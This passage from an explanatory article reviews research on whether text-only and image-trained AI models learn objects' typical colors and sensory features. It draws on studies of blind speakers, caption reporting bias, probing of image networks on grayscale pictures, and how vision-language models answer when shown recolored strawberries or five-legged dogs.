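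Other recent studies also find broad agreement with differences in detail. Speed and colleagues asked 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers to rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly people experience 100 things through each sense. Ratings for vision averaged 4.09 among blind participants and 4.36 among sighted ones, with no reliable difference, but blind participants gave higher ratings for touch. The question was about people in general, so the blind participants were reporting what they knew about sighted people's experience. Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025), in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, asked 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers to list the features of objects and act them out in gestures. The two groups' lists overlapped a great deal but differed in detail, most of all for animals. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges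 in the absence of vision* (2025) similarly found that blind and sighted people's similarity judgments differed more for birds and mammals than for places. Animals may therefore be unusually hard to learn about through language. Kim and colleagues suspected that agreement would be better for things that matter more in daily life.

### Learning by asking

Blind people learn from more than text. They touch and hear things, which helps with shape and size, and they know why people talk, so they can tell a joke or a hotel's name from a report about lions. But a language model processes far more text than anyone could read and has a better memory for facts. Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4 gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. The 50% of blind people who called bananas yellow therefore don't set an upper limit on what text can teach, and a system might not learn from text alone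 why stop signs are red, even though blind people understand it.

Speed and colleagues cite recent evidence that blind children hear largely the same kind of language as sighted children, even for purely visual words, so families don't seem to compensate by telling them more about colors. But blind people can also learn about colors by asking. A reader learns a car's color only if the writer chose to mention it, whereas someone who asks a driver, "What color is your car?" gets an answer whether the car is blue or white. The mention rate is then close to 1 for every color, so the frequency of each color in the answers largely matches its frequency in the world. If someone asked the owners of 20 cars picked at random from the 2025 production, there would be about a 95% chance that more of them would answer white than blue.

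## Whether images supply what text leaves out

A photograph of a car shows its color, as asking the owner would reveal it, even if nobody thought the color worth mentioning. A picture captioned only "our new car" can still show that the car is white. A vision-language model, which learns from images together with text, still has to connect the white pixels with the word "car". Photographs can also be a biased sample, because people choose what to photograph just as they choose what to write.

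### What image training adds to the word "banana"

CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for images and one for text, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. Training adjusts both networks so that the list for a picture is close to the list for its own caption and far from the lists for other captions. Most pictures of bananas show something yellow, so the text network's list for "banana" could reflect the color even if no caption states it.

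Paik and colleagues tested this without showing CLIP any pictures. CLIP can't complete a sentence, so they used the same kind of program as for GPT-2 and RoBERTa to predict CoDa's color distributions from the numbers that CLIP's text network produces.

| | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people after 13 training objects | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Correlation with people after 311 training objects | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
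| Divergence from people after 311 training objects | 0.137 | 0.123 | 0.065 |

CLIP's lead was small at first and grew with more training objects. Its divergence fell to 0.1 after training on 165 objects, while neither text-only model got that low with all 311. Its correlation of 0.64 is also higher than the largest GPT-3's 0.57, although GPT-3 had only five examples.

CLIP's results may not be due to pictures, because CLIP also learned from captions. In Norlund and colleagues' study, training on captions alone greatly improved BERT's color answers. A fair test would compare CLIP with a model trained on the same captions without pictures.

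Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison between BERT and Oscar, a version of BERT trained on pictures, their captions and the names of the objects in them. Again, the test questions came without pictures. With tuned prompts, Oscar's first choice of color was right for 68% of objects, compared with 47% for BERT, and its first choice of material was right for 66%, compared with 45%. Accuracy on shape rose only from 76% to 81%. Accuracy on size rose by less than 2 points, perhaps because a photograph doesn't show how big something is unless a familiar object is next to it.

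The reference answers came from Visual Genome, which was part of Oscar's training data. That could have given Oscar an advantage, but CLIP, which was trained on other images, did just as well when Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on each model's numerical representations. The classifier got 64% of colors right with CLIP, 63% with Oscar and 51% with BERT.

The pictures seem to help in addition to the captions, because Oscar matched CoDa more closely than the BERT that Zhang and colleagues had trained on caption text alone. Even the image-trained models were closer to the colors in Wikipedia than to CoDa, but by a smaller margin than ordinary BERT.

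### Ratings of sight, taste and movement

Text-only models might lack more than knowledge of color. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared four language models with people on about 4,442 words, from "flower" to "justice". GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images.

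The human ratings came from two existing collections. In one, 829 people had rated seven features that don't refer to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant something is and how easy it is to imagine. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience each thing through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body. Xu and colleagues gave each model the same instructions four times.

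People disagree about such ratings, so the standard was how well two people agree with each other. The table counts the features on which a model's agreement with individual people was not reliably lower than the agreement between two people.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven features without a particular sense or movement | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Six senses | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
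| Actions with five parts of the body | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The two text-only models never reached the human level on the senses or on movement, and neither did Gemini, even though it was trained on images.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether image training helps most with features related to sight. For each feature $d$, they calculated how much better the image-trained model's ratings correlated with people's than the text-only model's did:

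$$\Delta_d = \operatorname{artanh}(r_d^{\text{image}}) - \operatorname{artanh}(r_d^{\text{text}})$$

Here $r$ is the correlation with people's average ratings, and the function artanh stretches the scale near 1, where improvements are harder to make. They also correlated people's ratings of each feature with their ratings for sight, which gave 0.69 for how easy something is to imagine and 0.01 for taste. The correlation with sight accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but only 26% from PaLM to Gemini.

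The 70% is impressive, but it comes from only 18 features and one pair of models, which differ in more than their training on images. In the comparison with individual people, GPT-3.5 fell 2.8 standard deviations short of human agreement on taste, while GPT-4 matched it. Pictures don't show how things taste, so at least part of GPT-4's improvement probably came from something else, such as more text or a larger model. On sight, Gemini was still 1.8 standard deviations short, not much better than PaLM's 2.1. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of images, because the companies have published too little about how they trained these models.

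Text-only models may also have learned more than their ratings suggest. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) reports a finding by Wu and colleagues that further training on some of the human ratings can substantially improve a model's ratings for the senses. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study by Xu and colleagues, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how much sensory experience language already contains and whether the two can be separated. They suggest testing hearing and smell with models built for each sense.

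These ratings don't show whether a model can name the typical color of a particular object. A model could correctly answer that people experience bananas mainly by sight and still answer that most bananas are green.

### The usual color of a gray banana

Chen and colleagues tested whether networks that process images had learned the usual colors of objects. They collected up to five pictures for each of 708 kinds of objects that have a usual color, including 50 Pokémon characters. A network could detect yellow in a color picture of a banana without having learned that bananas are usually yellow, so they turned each picture gray. They then evened out its brightness, because a pale gray might reveal that the object was yellow or white.

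An image network turns a picture into a list of numbers $\mathbf{x}$. Chen and colleagues trained a probe, a simple program that predicts one of ten colors from that list:

$$P(c \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_c \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\mathbf{w}_{c'} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_{c'})}$$

The probe learns weights $\mathbf{w}_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each color $c$ from labeled pictures, while the image network stays fixed. It was trained on four-fifths of the kinds of objects and had to predict the colors of the rest. If bananas were among the rest, it could get them right only if the network's numbers for gray bananas were similar to those for gray lemons, gray daffodils or other yellow things.

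The table shows the probe's accuracy for four sizes of DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions. Always answering "white", the most common label, would score 14%.

| Parameters | Color pictures | Gray pictures | Gray, brightness evened out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 71% | 46% | 42% |
| 86 million | 77% | 49% | 44% |
| 304 million | 79% | 51% | 46% |
| 1.1 billion | 81% | 52% | 48% |

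DINOv2 learned without any words, so reporting bias can't have affected it. With brightness evened out, CLIP scored 42%, about the same as a DINOv2 of similar size. Captions therefore don't seem necessary for a network to associate a banana's shape with the look of other yellow things. But a network trained without words has no name for the color, so the name comes from the probe's labels.

Gray pictures might still contain traces of the original color. To check this, Chen and colleagues took recolored pictures, such as a blue strawberry, from *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) and turned them gray. A probe could then barely detect the new color, but it could still detect the usual one. This isn't quite conclusive, because the recoloring had preserved the shading, and a strawberry's pattern of light and dark could itself be a clue to its usual color.

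In another check, they trained a second probe to name the object and compared its prediction with the color prediction. If the object probe mistook a lemon for a lime, "green" counted as the correct color. In the later layers of four of the five networks, the predicted color was the usual one for the predicted object 55% to 65% of the time. The color prediction therefore depends partly on which object the network's numbers indicate. It may also depend on the object's general category. Leafy vegetables tend to be green, for example, so a probe could get an unfamiliar one right from its texture.

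Even if a probe can decode the color, the model may not use it. The probe learns its weights from the researchers' labeled examples, and the model need not combine its numbers in the same way. Chen and colleagues tested three vision-language models, which each pass an image network's output to a language model. They showed the models pictures of the 708 kinds of objects in gray and asked what color each object was in the picture and what color it typically is.

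| | Molmo | mPLUG-Owl | PaliGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "gray" for the color in the picture | 23% | 15% | 17% |
| Gave the right typical color | 45% | 26% | 4% |
| Probe decoded the typical color from the language model's numbers | 43% | 41% | 43% |

The probe did about equally well on all three models, but the models' own answers ranged from 4% to 45% correct. PaliGemma may have scored 4% partly because it misunderstood the question or answered in an unexpected form. Molmo's 45% isn't clear evidence of visual knowledge, because the model could recognize a gray banana by its shape and then answer "yellow" based on what its language model had learned from text.

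### What people photograph and what they write underneath

Photographs don't show a random sample of the world's objects either. The formula for text frequency also applies to a collection of photographs if the mention rate is replaced by the probability that someone photographs an object of a given color. As with text, the counts alone can't separate how common a color is from how likely people are to photograph it. A collection with equal numbers of blue and white cars could mean that the two colors are equally common, or that they are as common as in the 2025 production figures but people are 4.8 times as likely to photograph a blue car as a white one.

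But photographers have less reason than writers to be selective, since nobody avoids photographing a banana because it is yellow. The labels in Visual Genome suggest that photographs are a fairly good sample of objects' colors. For objects with one usual color, Zhang and colleagues found that the most frequent color label matched CoDa's first choice 80% of the time, compared with 36% for colors in Wikipedia. One mismatch was "mouse", because most of the mice in the photographs are computer mice, which are usually black, while CoDa's raters thought of the animal and chose white and gray. Photographs could also misrepresent the colors of cars if people mostly post pictures of sports cars, but none of these studies counted the colors of photographed cars.

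A model that learns from images also has to name the colors in them. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, tested six models on plain patches of color. On clear examples of the basic colors, the models' names matched people's 83% to 100% of the time. On a larger set that included in-between colors, they matched the names given by two computer models of human color naming 64% to 83% of the time. One model called a wide range of shades "blue", while another distinguished light blue from dark blue. Many cars are silver, charcoal or a blue that is nearly black, so two models could report different shares of blue cars in the same parking lot.

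Captions have a reporting bias too. Kamath and colleagues searched captions for words that express four kinds of information, such as "left of" for spatial relations, and checked samples by hand to exclude phrases like "right of way". In LAION, about 0.1% of captions described where things are in relation to each other, 0.1% what is absent, 0.2% what happens before or after, and 1.7% how many things there are.

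Models trained on these captions do poorly on the same things. Kamath and colleagues showed versions of CLIP a picture of two household objects and asked whether one was on, under, to the left of or to the right of the other. The models got 26% to 31% right, where guessing would get 25%. Across 32 models that varied in size and amount of training data, increasing either didn't help with this task. It did help with counting, but reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't help with spatial relations either, and it made counting much worse.

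Some newer models, including Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Flash, got 98% of the spatial questions right. Their developers haven't published the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether better captions or something else solved the problem. Negation remained difficult, and the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 65%.

People do include this information when asked for it. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. They took three sets from existing collections and wrote the fourth to ask for all four kinds of information. The table gives the percentage of captions that contained each kind.

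| | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | PixMo | The researchers' own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Numbers | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Absence | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

Caption writers mention a detail more often when instructed to include it, just as drivers are more likely to mention the color of the car when asked about it. Longer captions alone didn't have this effect, because people wrote more of what they would have mentioned anyway. Kamath and colleagues tested whether a model would benefit by training LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting accuracy rose from 50% to 54%, compared with 51% after training on the same number of ordinary examples.

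They left color out of the study because they consider it easier to learn. "Black" is common in captions, and black shoes are roughly the same color as a black horse, so a model can learn black from shoes and recognize it on a horse even if hardly anyone writes "black horse". It can also learn yellow from taxis and dresses and recognize it on a banana without ever reading "yellow banana". "Before" doesn't work this way, because the time before a game looks nothing like the time before an exam.

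This explains how a model can name the color of a banana it is shown. To report what color most bananas are, the model must also retain information from all the bananas it has been shown and use that information when asked.

### Blue strawberries and five-legged dogs

Golovanevsky and colleagues made their recolored pictures to test how models respond when a picture conflicts with what they have learned. They chose 575 objects with a well-known color, changed the color digitally and asked two questions about each picture: "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" For a strawberry recolored blue, the right answers are "blue" and "red". The table gives the accuracy of three models with about 7 billion parameters each.

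| Question | Object in the picture | LLaVA-Next | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "this" | Usual color | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| "this" | Changed color | 82% | 84% | 83% |
| "most" | Usual color | 84% | 87% | 85% |
| "most" | Changed color | 38% | 47% | 43% |

Expectation barely affected the models' answers about the picture. Most errors on the "this" questions were confusions between similar colors, such as gold and yellow. But the picture strongly affected the models' answers about strawberries in general.

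A model could answer the third row's questions correctly by using the color in the picture, without having learned the object's typical color. Only the fourth row distinguishes a model that has learned typical colors from one that copies the picture, and there the models were right less than half the time. That score may understate what they have learned, since one misleading picture could lead a model to the wrong answer even if it had learned the typical color.

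Golovanevsky and colleagues found signs that a model can favor an object's usual color before switching to the color in the picture. A model processes its input in layers, and they worked out which answer each layer would have led to. When they asked LLaVA-Next what color most strawberries are, the usual color often gained probability in the middle and later layers before the pictured color overtook it at the end. The leading answer changed at least once in 58% of LLaVA-Next's cases, but in only 25% of Qwen2-VL's and 11% of Janus-Pro's, so the other two models may not work this way.

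The researchers also changed the answers by altering a model's internal numbers. They recorded these numbers for the "most" and "this" questions about the same pictures, averaged the difference, and added it while the model was answering. Among the answers that had been wrong, 46% to 57% changed from the pictured color to the usual one. The opposite change, from the usual color to the pictured one, worked for 90% to 94%. So in about half the cases where the model had wrongly answered with the pictured color, the usual color was still available inside it.

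In counting, prior expectations usually override the image instead. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models to count the legs or stripes. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, they averaged 17% correct, and 76% of their answers were the usual number. They were right about only 2% of the animals with an extra leg. GPT-5 and Grok-4 did similarly badly.

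Removing the background raised accuracy from 17% to 38%, and writing the subject's name on the picture lowered it by 2 to 6 points. Both results suggest that recognizing the subject triggers the expected answer. But the models also have trouble counting. They got only 22% right on grids of dots and tally marks that Vo and colleagues invented, so they couldn't have remembered the answers. Many of those mistakes, however, followed the pattern of the surrounding cells. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark.

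As with the gray bananas, the image networks' numbers contained the information, and a probe could use them to predict how many legs an animal had with 95% accuracy. The researchers suspect that the language model's learned associations then interfere.

Perhaps the results for color and leg count differ because recoloring a strawberry changes nearly all of it, while adding a leg to an animal changes only a small part of the picture. The results for size fit this explanation. Golovanevsky and colleagues made pictures in which a fly was larger than a strawberry, and two of the models then answered only 23% and 32% of the questions about typical sizes correctly. So models tend to generalize from a picture when the change is obvious and to overlook the change when it is small.

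Golovanevsky and colleagues excluded objects without a strong usual color, which ruled out cars. But cars vary more in color than strawberries, so a single picture would probably influence a model's answer about cars more. If someone shows the model a photograph of a blue car and asks what color most cars are, it may well answer "blue."
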